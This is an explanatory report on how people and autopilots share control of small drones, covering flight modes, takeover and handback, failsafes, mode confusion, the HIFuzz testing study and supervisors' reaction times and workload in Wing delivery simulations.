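# Shared human and autonomous control of small drones: takeover, handback and learning

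## Who controls a small drone in flight

A small drone is an unmanned aircraft together with its ground equipment. United States rules set the weight limit at 55 pounds (25 kg). People use small drones to inspect roofs and power lines, search for missing hikers and deliver shopping. Nearly all of them carry an autopilot, onboard software that keeps the aircraft steady and can often fly an entire mission without anyone steering. Under current US rules, one person, the remote pilot, is legally responsible for the flight, but what that person does varies widely. Some remote pilots steer second by second, while others watch several aircraft on a screen from an office several states away and step in only when something looks wrong.

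### One delivery, stage by stage

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, describes a pharmacy order in a published walk-through (Wing, 2021). A customer orders medicine through an app, and a shop worker packs it and requests an aircraft. Wing's software then plans the route to the shop and on to the customer's house. The drone runs its own pre-flight checks and stays on the ground if it finds a fault. Otherwise it takes off vertically, flies to the shop, hovers about 7 metres above the pickup spot and lowers a hook on a winch. The shop worker attaches the package, and nobody else handles anything until the customer collects it. The drone climbs to 30 or 40 metres and flies like an aeroplane at close to 110 km/h to a house 7 km away, which takes around four minutes. It hovers there to winch the package down, then flies back and lands on a charging pad.

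In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes pilots in Palo Alto and the Dallas area who each oversee several flights at once, sometimes in other states. They have no joystick or live camera picture. They monitor mission progress, weather, other air traffic and system health, and respond to alerts. If an aircraft needs physical handling, for instance because it is badly positioned on its charging pad, a ground worker attends to it. This is Wing's own description of its system working as designed, and Blanks doesn't say how often the pilots have to act.

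The customer and the shop choose the cargo and destination, Wing's software plans the path, and onboard checks determine whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The pilots make safety decisions about local weather and air traffic, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Zipline, another delivery company, has already made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries over more than 130 million autonomous miles, as Scientific American reported. But the final US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, where the responsible person cannot see the drone unaided, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

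### Four layers, from milliseconds to hours

A pilot can do without a joystick because flying a drone involves several jobs that happen on very different timescales. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) divides them into stabilisation (milliseconds), collision avoidance (seconds), navigation (minutes to hours) and coordination (before take-off). The boundaries are rough but a good guide to where a person can help.

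Stabilisation keeps the aircraft upright and pointed the right way. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, does it with a chain of controllers, each of which feeds the next. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* set out the chain for a multicopter, a drone held up by several rotors. The outermost controller compares the aircraft's position with the position it should have and multiplies the error by a fixed number to get a velocity:

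commanded velocity = K × (target position − estimated position)

A second controller turns the error in velocity into an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt angle and an amount of thrust. A third turns the error in tilt into a rate of rotation. The innermost controller corrects the error in that rate, and a final step divides the resulting effort among the motors. According to the architecture notes for PX4, most motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 readings a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light. About fifty readings arrive in that time, so a person has no useful role at this layer.

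Collision avoidance can leave a pilot little time to react, since a drone flying at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second. A pilot who is already watching the aircraft with the sticks in hand may be able to swerve in time. One who is in an office with no camera view and several other flights to monitor is much less likely to manage it, so the task is left to the detect and avoid function, which finds other aircraft and steers clear of them.

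Navigation suits people far better because they have minutes to think and the useful interventions are simple: wait, go around, come home, land now. People may also know things that the drone's sensors cannot detect. Conrad and colleagues give as examples other operators' flight intentions, airspace restrictions and extra traffic information.

Much of what looks like decision-making in flight is settled before take-off, when there is no hurry. People draw the route and the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, and choose what the aircraft will do if its battery runs low or it loses its radio link. According to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, PX4 checks an uploaded plan against the geofence and will not start a mission that conflicts with it.

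### What the sticks do in each flight mode

A flight mode is the autopilot setting that defines what the sticks do and what the software does by itself. The mode determines where the pilot's command enters the chain of controllers. A typical hand-held transmitter has two sticks, which together control roll (tilt left or right), pitch (tilt forward or back), yaw (turn on the spot) and throttle. The table follows PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* and the pages on the individual modes.

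| Mode (PX4's name) | What the sticks do | What happens with the sticks released |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilised (Stabilized) | Roll and pitch set the tilt angle, yaw sets the turning rate, throttle sets the thrust | The drone levels out but keeps its momentum; wind can move it sideways, up or down |
| Altitude hold (Altitude) | Roll and pitch tilt the drone, throttle sets the rate of climb or descent | It levels out and keeps its height, but drifts |
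| Position hold (Position) | Roll and pitch set acceleration over the ground, rather like a car's accelerator pedal | It brakes to a stop and holds the spot against the wind |
| Automatic mission (Mission) | By default, moving them switches the drone to position hold | It flies the uploaded plan |
| Command by an onboard computer (Offboard) | Nothing, apart from the switches that change mode | It follows the positions, speeds or angles that the other computer sends |
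| Return to launch (Return) | No stick input needed; the pilot can switch to another mode | It climbs to a safe height, flies to its home point or another safe location, and lands |

Even in Acro, the most manual mode, used for loops and rolls, the innermost controller keeps running. Letting go of the sticks only stops the rotation, so an upside-down drone stays upside down.

When a pilot releases the sticks in wind or at speed, the drone stops in position hold but drifts in altitude hold. On a calm day, a hovering drone may behave much the same in both. The mode can also change without the pilot touching a switch. If the position estimate fails in Position mode, perhaps because the satellite signal is lost, PX4 drops to Altitude mode, or to Stabilized mode if it has no height estimate either. PX4 also has an Altitude Cruise mode, in which the drone stays tilted and keeps travelling after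 the pilot releases the sticks.

Mode names differ between autopilots. ArduPilot, the other big open-source project, calls its GPS-based position hold Loiter and its return mode RTL. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* also lists a separate mode, PosHold, which gives the pilot manual roll and pitch whenever the sticks are off centre. Its closest mode to Offboard is Guided, in which a ground station commands the drone to fly to single points.

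Offboard mode is a common way to connect experimental software to an aircraft. A second computer, often riding on the drone, sends targets, and PX4 handles the levels of control below them. The computer can request a position and leave the rest to the autopilot, or it can command the motors directly and bypass all the controllers. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the computer must send a "proof of life" signal twice a second. If the signals stop for longer than a set time, PX4 leaves the mode and lands or takes another configured action. With ROS 2, a common robotics framework, this signal is separate from the targets, so a program that stops sending targets but keeps sending the signal will not trigger the failsafe, the preset emergency response. The same page is ambiguous about what the pilot's sticks can do in this mode. It describes manual control as disabled except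 for mode changes, but it also lists a setting that lets a quick stick movement switch the drone to Position mode.

### In the loop, on the loop, and changes of control

The usual terms for the human role depend on what happens when the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the flight, or its next step, depends on that person's input. Someone flying in Position mode is in the loop, and so is a searcher whose drone hovers over a warm shape in the trees until she confirms it is worth a closer look. A human is on the loop if the aircraft carries on unless the person intervenes, as is the case for Wing's pilots. In this report, a "supervisor" is anyone on the loop, whether they watch one self-flying drone or many.

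A supervisor is anyone who watches one or more self-flying drones and may intervene.

Control authority is the power to decide which command the aircraft executes at a given moment. The simulation that Conrad and colleagues built makes the idea concrete. Their drone flies at constant speed in a flat plane, and at each step its navigation software proposes a turn *a*, a number between −1 and 1. The drone's heading then changes like this:

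new heading = old heading + maximum turn rate × *ā* × time step

Here *ā* is the turn that the drone actually executes. Normally it equals *a*, the software's proposal, but during an interruption it comes from another source instead. The interruption is a takeover if it comes from a person, and an automatic override if it comes from an automatic backup, such as a detect-and-avoid system that turns the drone away from a helicopter. Handback returns control authority to the main flight software afterwards. In shared control, human and machine commands determine *ā* together.

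An ordinary survey flight can include a takeover and a handback within a minute. For example, a supervisor sees a crane near the route, switches from Mission to Position mode, flies around the crane and switches back. By default, PX4 then flies the drone towards the waypoint it was heading for before the takeover. If the camera was taking survey pictures when the supervisor took over, the drone instead returns to the last waypoint it passed and repeats the leg to avoid a gap in the survey.

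### Written rules and learned policies

That resume behaviour is a written rule, meaning that a programmer anticipated the case and specified what should happen. The formula that turns a position error into a velocity is another. A learned policy is also a rule for choosing actions, but it comes from training. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, which turns sensor readings into a command.

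In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to raise a score called the reward. The reward that Conrad and colleagues use goes up as the drone gets closer to its destination, with a bonus for arriving. It goes down with every time step, when another aircraft comes within a set safe distance, when the turn command changes abruptly, and when the drone collides or runs into the boundary. People choose the weights on these terms, and so decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid a close pass. Imitation learning uses a person's example instead of a score. The training data pair what the drone sensed with what a human pilot did, and the algorithm adjusts the network until its commands resemble the pilot's.

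The case for learning is strongest in crowded and uncertain airspace. Conventional avoidance methods use geometry and behave predictably as long as their assumptions about other aircraft hold, but they have to solve the problem repeatedly in flight, and the computing load grows when many aircraft interact. With a learned method, much of that work is done during training, before the flight. However, nobody can predict by reading the trained network how it will behave in situations its developers never tested, which is one reason to keep a person or an automatic backup ready to interrupt it.

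### When the command link drops

The command link is the radio or network connection that carries commands to the drone and its status back to the operator. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists ordinary ways the link can fail: the operator switches off the ground station, the drone flies out of range, a radio loses power or a wire comes loose.

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes what a drone does when it loses the signal from the pilot's sticks. The drone keeps following the last stick position it received until a timeout expires, so if the pilot was pushing forward, it continues forward. PX4 advises keeping the timeout short for this reason. The drone then normally hovers for a set delay in case the signal comes back, and after that it carries out the action the operator chose in advance, typically a return or a landing. If it has no global position, it can't return and tries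 to land instead, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. When two failures call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, if loss of the sticks calls for a return and loss of the ground station calls for a landing, a drone that loses both will land.

Operators can set both PX4 and ArduPilot to continue an automatic mission after the stick signal is lost, which may well be sensible for a drone that was already flying itself. PX4 also has an option that makes a manually flown drone switch to a hover when it loses its stick signal, without raising a failsafe alarm. This option is meant for cases such as several drones on one ground station.

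An autopilot can respond to a lost radio link only if it detects the loss. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns about cheap receivers that hold every channel at its last value when contact ends, because the autopilot then cannot detect that the link is gone. An ArduPilot drone that has started to return keeps returning even after the radio reconnects. To restore the earlier mode, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and then back.

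A supervisor, however skilled, is therefore an unreliable last defence, because both the takeover command and the information that would prompt it have to travel over the link. Link loss can also coincide with other problems. A power fault may disable the radio and damage something else, and a drone that has strayed off course may fly out of range. Conrad and colleagues allow for navigation software that runs in a control centre on the ground, in which case a broken link cuts off the software and the supervisor at once. Any response that has to work in these conditions must already be on the aircraft. People remain useful for slower problems, such as a storm front or newly closed airspace, where a few seconds without contact matter little.

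## How a person takes control from the autopilot

When the command link is working, a takeover may last only a second or two, but it has several steps. Something alerts the supervisor to a problem. The supervisor decides what to do and moves a stick or a switch. The autopilot then either changes flight mode or rejects the command. If it changes mode, the person starts flying the aircraft at whatever height, speed and tilt it had a moment earlier.

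### The cue and the decision

A person might take control because of an alert on the ground station, a change in the sound of the motors, or the sight of the drone going the wrong way. On 3 August 2023, a search-and-rescue drone was flying home from a test with a wrong altitude reading. The mission gave heights in metres above sea level, so the drone headed for a waypoint alarmingly close to the ground, and the remote pilot had to step in immediately. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the bug report in a study of how the team's own drones respond to human actions. The software could hardly have warned the pilot when its altitude reading was wrong, so somebody had to be watching the drone.

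When PX4 detects a fault, it hovers briefly before most failsafe actions, which gives the pilot time to choose a different action. The pilot has to use a mode switch or the ground station, because stick movements don't override the autopilot during the hover.

Instead of flying by hand, a supervisor can order the drone to hover, return or land while the autopilot keeps flying it. That is often enough when the problem is a closed road or an approaching storm. These commands don't help if the autopilot itself is failing, and a return also depends on a position estimate that may be wrong. ArduPilot's *Stabilize Mode* therefore advises pilots to switch to a manual mode such as Stabilize, which doesn't need GPS, whenever the autopilot fails to control the aircraft.

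### Sticks, switches and refusals

Until recently, PX4 decided whether a pilot wanted control by how far a stick was from its centre. A stick that rested slightly off centre could take over by accident. Version 1.18 uses the speed of the movement instead, according to PX4's release notes:

stick speed = change in stick position ÷ time taken

The default threshold is a stick speed of 1 unit per second, which a pilot reaches by moving a stick half its travel in about half a second. The drone then switches to Position mode, or to Altitude mode if it has no position estimate. Holding a stick still doesn't trigger the switch, wherever the stick is, but unfortunately neither does a slow, careful push. If a pilot takes two seconds to move the stick the same distance, its speed is 0.25 units per second, and the drone continues its mission.

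The new rule covers multicopters, and also vertical take-off aeroplanes while they are hovering. It applies in Offboard mode too, where another computer supplies the commands, so a sharp stick movement takes control there unless the operator has disabled the feature. When operators upgrade, PX4 carries over an old setting that turned stick override off completely, but they have to redo any other adjustment. If they load a settings file from the previous version, even the "off" setting doesn't transfer, so stick override will be on if the drone is new or has been reset.

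In ArduPilot's multicopter software, by contrast, the autopilot ignores the roll, pitch and throttle sticks during a mission, and the pilot takes over by moving the flight-mode switch, according to ArduPilot's *Auto Mode*. The yaw stick still works, so the pilot can turn the drone's nose, perhaps to aim a fixed camera, until the autopilot tries to retake control of yaw at the next waypoint. ArduPilot's *AUTO Mode*, which covers fixed-wing aircraft, says that by default the pilot can steer with the sticks while the aircraft stays in its automatic mode. A pilot who grabs the sticks in a hurry will therefore take over a PX4 multicopter, only turn an ArduPilot multicopter, and steer an ArduPilot aeroplane without ending its mission.

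A mode switch is a clearer signal than a stick movement, but the autopilot can reject it. According to ArduPilot's *Auxiliary Functions*, a multicopter can reject a mode whose conditions it doesn't meet. For example, it won't enter Loiter, the GPS-based position hold, without a GPS lock. An ArduPilot aeroplane changes mode anyway and operates as well as it can. PX4 also blocks modes whose conditions it can't meet. A pilot who selects position hold because the GPS is malfunctioning may therefore find that the mode doesn't change, and has to notice this and choose another mode while the drone is still misbehaving.

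### Stopping the motors

As a last resort, the pilot can use PX4's kill switch, which stops all the motors at once, so a flying drone starts to fall. If the pilot moves the switch back within five seconds, the motors restart. After that, the drone disarms and the motors stay off until someone arms it again. PX4 also has a stick gesture, off by default, that kills the motors and can't be reversed without rebooting the autopilot.

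Most falling drones would hit the ground in less than five seconds. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls about 123 metres in that time, slightly more than the 400-foot (122-metre) height limit on the flights Chambers and colleagues describe. A drone falling from 30 metres hits the ground in about two and a half seconds, and the pilot would have to restart the motors well before then to have a chance of saving it.

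ArduPilot offers a three-position switch to make mistakes less harmful. The high position arms the drone and the low position stops the motors. If a pilot knocks the switch to low by accident, quickly moving it back to the middle or high position allows the drone to recover in the air. With ArduPilot's ordinary arm/disarm switch, the low position disarms the drone unconditionally.

### What carries over into the new mode

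Switching modes changes what the sticks do, but it doesn't move them or slow the aircraft. The throttle is especially troublesome because its position often has no effect during an automatic mission, so the pilot can forget about it.

Position mode is fairly forgiving of a badly placed throttle stick at takeover. The stick sets a rate of climb or descent, and PX4's *Position Mode (Multicopter)* lists default limits of 3 metres per second up and 1 metre per second down. If the stick is at the bottom when the pilot takes over, the drone sinks slowly.

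In Stabilized mode, the throttle stick controls thrust. PX4's *Manual/Stabilized Mode (Multicopter)* explains that the autopilot rescales the stick position and sends it directly to the step that divides thrust among the motors. With the default settings, a centred stick gives the thrust needed to hover, a lower one makes the drone sink faster and faster, and a higher one makes it climb. Low throttle has a more severe effect in ArduPilot's equivalent mode. Unless the operator has turned on AirMode, which keeps stabilisation working at idle throttle, pulling the throttle fully down in flight drops the motors to their minimum speed and the drone tumbles. This happens because a multicopter keeps itself level by running some motors faster than others.

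The drone's speed and tilt also carry over when the pilot takes control. A fast-moving drone keeps its momentum. An autopilot holding position in a strong wind keeps the drone tilted into the wind. If the pilot then switches to Stabilized with the roll and pitch sticks centred, the drone levels out and the wind begins to push it away.

In an undated ArduPilot forum thread, *Protecting against pilot error when switching to stabilize with the throttle down*, a developer of ground-station software asks whether the autopilot should prevent this error. The developer had crashed a couple of drones by forgetting to raise the throttle, and had customers who destroyed aircraft worth $5,000 to $10,000. In a simulator, a drone switched to Stabilize with the throttle at minimum fell about 100 metres to the ground, and it would not change to an automatic mode until the throttle was raised. When the developer's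 program forced the throttle to its middle position and then changed mode, the drone recovered after falling one to three metres.

The developer suggested that the autopilot should refuse Stabilize if the drone was flying with the throttle at minimum. Other pilots objected. One had needed instant manual control during survey work in winds gusting to 56 km/h, when the automatic mode wasn't strong enough to cope, and said a pilot has a couple of seconds at most in an emergency. Another said that Stabilize with no throttle is a useful way to crash on purpose. The second objection seems weak, because a motor-stop switch does that job. The first is better, because a refusal would delay the pilot when there is least time to react. Several contributors preferred to fix the transmitter, with a sprung throttle that returns to the middle or an alarm when the stick drops below a quarter of its range.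 The evidence is anecdotes and simulator runs, which don't show how often the mistake happens, but the mechanism is simple enough and consistent with the documentation.

### The flight that reached 734 feet

*HIFuzz* reports an incident from spring 2023, when Chambers and colleagues were flying an autonomous drone with a remote pilot who normally only supervised. One corner of the planned route crossed the geofence, and the pilot hadn't configured any action for a breach. When the drone reached the boundary, it switched to Stabilized mode, flew north and climbed rapidly to 734 feet (224 metres) above the ground. The legal limit was 400 feet.

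A replay of the flight data showed that the pilot had left the throttle just above neutral at the start of the flight. This made no difference while the software was in charge, but in Stabilized mode that throttle setting commanded slightly more thrust than the drone needed to hover, and nothing in that mode limits the height. Even 5 per cent more thrust than the drone's weight would accelerate it upward at about 0.5 metres per second squared. Without air resistance, the drone would be 25 metres higher after ten seconds and almost 100 metres higher after twenty. In Position mode, PX4 ignores small throttle movements around the centre, so the same stick position might well have left the drone hovering.

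The pilot also lost track of where the drone was going and was slow to respond. The team suspected that wind contributed too. Chambers and colleagues list the pilot's mistakes but call it short-sighted to blame the operator, and the history of the throttle setting supports this view. By default, PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors would start, but anyone who later took over needed it in the middle. The team had therefore told its pilots to move the stick to neutral during take-off, in case of an emergency. Pilots almost always remembered, but they often got the position slightly wrong while trying to supervise several drones taking off at once.

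### Searching for bad takeovers

Chambers and colleagues then looked for other human actions that their system couldn't handle. They adapted fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. Their inputs included actions a pilot might take at different moments in a flight.

They started with two incidents from the 272 issues in their software records. One was the geofence breach. The other was a takeover in which the pilot switched to Stabilized mode with the throttle down, after which the drone wobbled and landed hard. From these they built a set of possible tests by combining seven flight modes, six stages of flight, seven throttle positions, two wind strengths and various geofence settings. The simulated pilot could change mode, move the throttle or kill the motors. This gave about 160,500 configurations, before varying the exact timing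 of each action.

The team ran 700 of these tests in simulation, with software sending the commands that a pilot's transmitter normally would. The team flagged flights that went too high, lasted too long, landed too fast or didn't finish the mission. An algorithm sorted the results into nine groups of similar tests, and the researchers picked 29 to repeat with people, favouring abnormal results and borderline cases. Two team members ran these, still in simulation. One set up the tests while the other used a real hand-held transmitter and followed prompts from a phone app.

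Four reviewers judged the 29 flights. They immediately agreed that nine were problematic and eight were acceptable, then debated the other twelve, ending with 19 problematic and 10 acceptable. The flights show that the system responded badly to actions a pilot could plausibly take. The 19 problematic flights don't give a failure rate for ordinary takeovers, because the team chose tests to find problems. The person with the transmitter also knew what to do and when, so the study didn't measure how often a surprised pilot would make the same mistakes.

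In one test, the tester switched the drone to Stabilized while it was climbing under software control. It kept flying until it was 377 metres high and more than 550 metres from where it should have been, and the tester had to order it to land. Chambers and colleagues attribute this to the drone's existing path and momentum. They suggest moving the Stabilized switch to a less prominent place on the transmitter and adding a monitor that detects this kind of runaway flight.

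The reviewers grouped the problems into eight types:

| Type of problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sticks in the wrong position | The drone climbs, sinks or leaves its course when the person gets control |
| Missing failsafe settings | The operator doesn't configure every drone in the fleet consistently |
| Autopilot ignores the person | Human and machine commands conflict |
| Unsuitable switch options | The transmitter offers modes that the operator shouldn't use |
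| Unannounced mode changes | The drone changes mode and the person doesn't understand its behaviour |
| Badly timed mode changes | The person selects a mode that doesn't suit the stage of flight |
| Wrong flying technique | The person doesn't apply the skills that the current mode requires |
| Loss of situation awareness | After a complicated series of events, the person no longer understands what the drone is doing and can't recover |

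Five of the 29 tests involved wrong stick positions, and in two of those the throttle was the problem. Pilots had said that the trouble was stress and workload during take-off, so the researchers reprogrammed the take-off routine to let the drone start with the throttle already in neutral. Pilots then no longer had to move it there, whereas a reminder would have given them one more thing to deal with. The researchers also added alerts for a throttle that is out of place after take-off. A field flight confirmed that the new routine worked.

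That confirmation is valuable because the team had previously dealt with a bug that never appeared in the simulator. For several months, it affected about one in seven real take-offs. A single successful flight wouldn't rule out a fault of that kind. When the study came out, the team had not yet developed most of its other fixes or tested with users how well particular alerts and recommendations worked.

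### When the autopilot keeps giving commands

Three of the tests ended with the pilot using the kill switch. In one, the drone landed immediately, as the team wanted. In another, it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the onboard software kept sending commands that conflicted with the pilot's, and the drone crashed.

The drone's software had failed to detect that a person was intervening, a fault Chambers and colleagues hadn't anticipated before the tests uncovered it. They compare the "tug-of-war" between person and software with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

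A conflict like this can occur when a second computer is planning the flight and doesn't detect that the autopilot has correctly switched to a manual mode. PX4's documentation warns about a version of this problem with ROS 2, the robotics framework. PX4 can't distinguish commands sent through ROS 2 from those of its own controllers, so the external program must send flight targets only in Offboard mode. If it continues in another mode, the two sets of commands are likely to conflict, with possibly catastrophic results. Chambers and colleagues don't attribute their crash to this problem, but the remedy would be similar. The second computer has to detect the takeover and stop sending commands.

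The tests also revealed a problem with a transmitter switch that let pilots select Offboard mode by hand. The drone then stopped responding to commands from the transmitter, so a pilot who hit the switch by mistake in an emergency would have given control straight back to the software.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means that a person believes the aircraft is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode but expects it to behave differently. In either case, the person's inputs may suit the behavior they expect but not how the aircraft actually behaves. For example, a pilot might release the sticks to stop a drone that is in altitude hold, which maintains height but not horizontal position.

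The number of modes makes it harder to keep track of which one the drone is in. ArduPilot has 25 for multicopters, though pilots regularly use only about ten. The switch positions can also differ from the drone's current mode. In ArduPilot, an operator can assign modes to several switches, and the most recently selected mode takes effect. Suppose a pilot turns on a Loiter switch, then an Auto switch, and then moves the main mode switch to Stabilize. The drone is in Stabilize, but the other two switches are still set to Loiter and Auto. If the pilot now turns the Auto switch off, the drone stays in Stabilize because Auto wasn't the current mode. Stick override in PX4 creates a similar mismatch because the drone changes to Position mode while the mode switch stays where it was.

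Whether an emergency control works can depend on the flight mode. PX4's arm/disarm switch stops the motors in flight in Stabilized and Acro, but has no effect in Position mode or during a mission until the drone has landed. The kill switch works in all of these modes. A pilot who has practised with one switch and reaches for the other could get no response or drop the aircraft.

Unannounced mode changes are particularly awkward because the person hasn't touched anything and has no reason to check. Chambers and colleagues found such changes in their tests, and missing alerts were a recurring cause of lost situation awareness. An alert that gives only the new mode's name, such as "stabilized", may not be enough for a supervisor who hasn't flown by hand for months. With "you are controlling height", they would know what to do next.

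### When the machine starts the takeover

The drone that climbed to 734 feet changed mode without the pilot asking, so control passed to a person who wasn't ready for it. Operators can also set up this kind of transfer deliberately, by configuring PX4 to switch to Position mode if it loses contact with the computer flying the drone in Offboard mode. This is reasonable because the drone will brake and hold its place while the pilot works out what happened.

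Disengaging is much more dangerous when the autopilot can barely control the aircraft. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) examines this problem in crewed aircraft, where many autopilots disengage once they become ineffective. The pilot then has to take over at what may be the worst possible time. A good autopilot can make the surprise worse because it compensates for a fault so well that the flight looks normal until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

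Eraslan and colleagues propose watching how much control remains. They use the term "capacity for maneuver" for the distance between the current command to an actuator, such as a motor or a control surface, and the most that the actuator can do. In its simplest form:

capacity for maneuver = maximum command − size of current command

Suppose an autopilot is using 40 per cent of a control surface's range, leaving 60 per cent in reserve. Damage then halves the effect of the surface. The autopilot has to use 80 per cent to get the same result, and the reserve falls to 20 per cent. The aircraft may still be on course. But if a gust now requires a correction that would have taken 15 per cent before the damage, the autopilot needs another 30 per cent and has only 20.

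Eraslan and colleagues tested two ways of using this measure. In one, the pilot monitors the remaining capacity and takes over when it becomes dangerously low, without waiting for the autopilot to disengage. Taking over earlier gives the pilot more room to recover, but the control surface is still damaged, and a person generally reacts more slowly than an autopilot.

In the other scheme, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot helps it to adapt. The pilot assesses the failure and enters two numbers. One is an estimate of how much effect the damaged actuators still have. The other, μ, determines how strongly the autopilot holds back as it approaches the limit. When the size of the command it wants exceeds a soft limit a little below the real one, it adjusts the command like this:

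adjusted command = (wanted command + μ × soft limit) ÷ (1 + μ)

Suppose the actuator's real limit is 100, the soft limit is 80 and the autopilot commands 110. With μ = 0, the command stays at 110 and the actuator hits its limit. With μ = 4, the command drops to 86, which leaves 14 in reserve, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely. Eraslan and colleagues call this "graceful command degradation" and leave the pilot to judge how much performance to give up.

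The participants flew simulated aircraft with sudden actuator failures. They included an airline pilot and flight instructor with 2,600 hours of experience, and several university students whom the researchers had trained for the task. Interaction based on capacity for maneuver led to smaller tracking errors and more remaining capacity overall. These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence for small drones because the experiment included only one professional pilot and did not test small drones.

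The idea should also work for drones, because a multicopter's motors have limits too and its autopilot already calculates their commands. A ground station could warn the supervisor when a motor has been working close to its maximum for some time, while the drone can still hover or land. A pilot would need control sticks and recent practice to take over by hand. Wing's pilots, who have no joystick, could use the warning only to choose a safer action for the autopilot to carry out.

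## How quickly a supervisor can react, and how many drones one can watch

A warning on the ground station is useful only if the supervisor has time to act on it. The drone keeps flying while the supervisor notices the warning, works out what it means and chooses a response, and it often travels farther in those seconds than it needs to brake. A supervisor watching twenty drones may also be busy with another one when the warning comes.

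### The time budget

The distance a drone uses up between the first sign of trouble and a full stop has two parts:

distance used = speed × (noticing + understanding + acting + link delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The first term is the distance the drone covers at full speed before any command reaches it. The second is the braking distance, which is the stopping time multiplied by the average speed while braking. If the drone brakes steadily, the stopping time in seconds is speed ÷ braking, and the average speed is half the original speed.

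A multicopter flying at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. Suppose the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice an alert, 1.5 seconds to understand it and 1 second to press a button, and the command link adds half a second. The drone travels 90 metres in those 6 seconds before it starts to brake, so it stops 112.5 metres after the alert.

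Halving the six-second reaction time would shorten the stopping distance by 45 metres, whereas doubling the braking force would shorten it by only about 11. An onboard system that reacted in half a second would stop the same drone in 30 metres, which is why collision avoidance should usually run on the aircraft.

The formula also gives a speed limit. If a supervisor can first see an obstacle on the camera from 60 metres away and still needs six seconds to react, the drone must fly no faster than about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h).

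Link delay counts in both directions, because the picture is already slightly old when the supervisor sees it and the command then takes time to reach the drone. In the example, the delay is a quarter of a second each way. If it were a full second each way, the drone would travel another 22.5 metres, which equals its braking distance.

Stopping isn't always the right response. A winged drone in forward flight has to turn, climb or change to hovering flight, and a drone that stops in front of an approaching helicopter is still in the way. The time before the manoeuvre begins matters just as much in these cases.

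The six seconds are an example, and a real supervisor may take much longer. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how people judge moral responsibility when they oversee drones, participants watched ten 40-second flight videos. A sound signalled that control was passing to them. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 255 metres in the full 17 seconds.

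The researchers made every action in the last video lead to a crash so that all participants would experience a bad outcome. A real supervisor can face the same situation if they receive control when the drone is already too close to stop.

### Six Wing pilots and a change in the weather

Evidence on people who supervise many drones is limited. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviewed about 100 papers for *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). It found no field studies of vehicles flying the kinds of missions that operators envisage. The experiments used between two and twenty vehicles, and most participants had no drone pilot's certificate. The studies also relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own workload, and few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

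Some of the same researchers later ran a more realistic test with six of Wing's own pilots on the company's delivery simulator (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*). Each pilot did two one-hour sessions. On average, about 29 drones were in the air in the first session and 76 in the second, with a peak of 96. Quiet ten-minute periods alternated with events that the pilots also meet at work: first one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two, and finally bad weather.

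The pilots could pause the system, which stops any more drones from leaving on deliveries. Wing's pilots can also order a drone to land immediately, but they very rarely do, and the researchers left that command out of the test.

The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. On their scale of 0 to 100, scores below 20 mean underload, or having too little to do, and scores of 60 or more mean overload. No pilot's estimated overall workload reached overload in any condition, and the larger fleet made little difference. The pilots' own ratings were in the underload range throughout.

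The pilots' activity helps to explain this. More than 70 per cent of their interactions were with a map of crewed aircraft, mostly to get details about a particular one. Only about 15 per cent were with the screen that showed Wing's drones. There is one map of crewed traffic and one weather report whether the fleet has 30 drones or 90, so a larger fleet need not create much more work. The pilots averaged about 206 interactions in the busier second session, down from 263 in the first. Some of that drop probably came from practice, because they consulted the written procedures less and asked fewer questions the second time.

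The pilots were much less reliable at noticing the weather. The researchers had told them roughly when to expect a new report, and it appeared a little over two minutes into the last ten-minute period. In one version, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots (22 to 41 km/h), which changed a few characters in a line of coded text. The pilots should have paused deliveries, but four of the six in the first session hadn't done so after more than two minutes, and three still hadn't after more than five and a half.

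A Wing drone at cruising speed covers about 10 kilometres in that time, so a drone that left after the weather changed could have reached a customer before its pilot reacted. The researchers couldn't alter the live conditions shown by Wing's usual weather tools, so they put the weather report on a slide instead. The delays therefore don't measure how quickly Wing's pilots respond at work, but they do show that trained people who expect a change can overlook it for minutes. That makes a six-second budget optimistic for anything that doesn't trigger an alarm.

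The pilots did better in the second session, which Adams and colleagues attributed to learning. But one pilot failed in both sessions to identify a crewed aircraft that the researchers had added to the map.

The pilots answered more than 92 per cent of the situation awareness questions correctly. This average overstates their awareness because two of the three questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status and whether its operability would change, and the right answer was "no" for most of the hour. A pilot who always said "no" would have scored well on those two questions until the weather changed.

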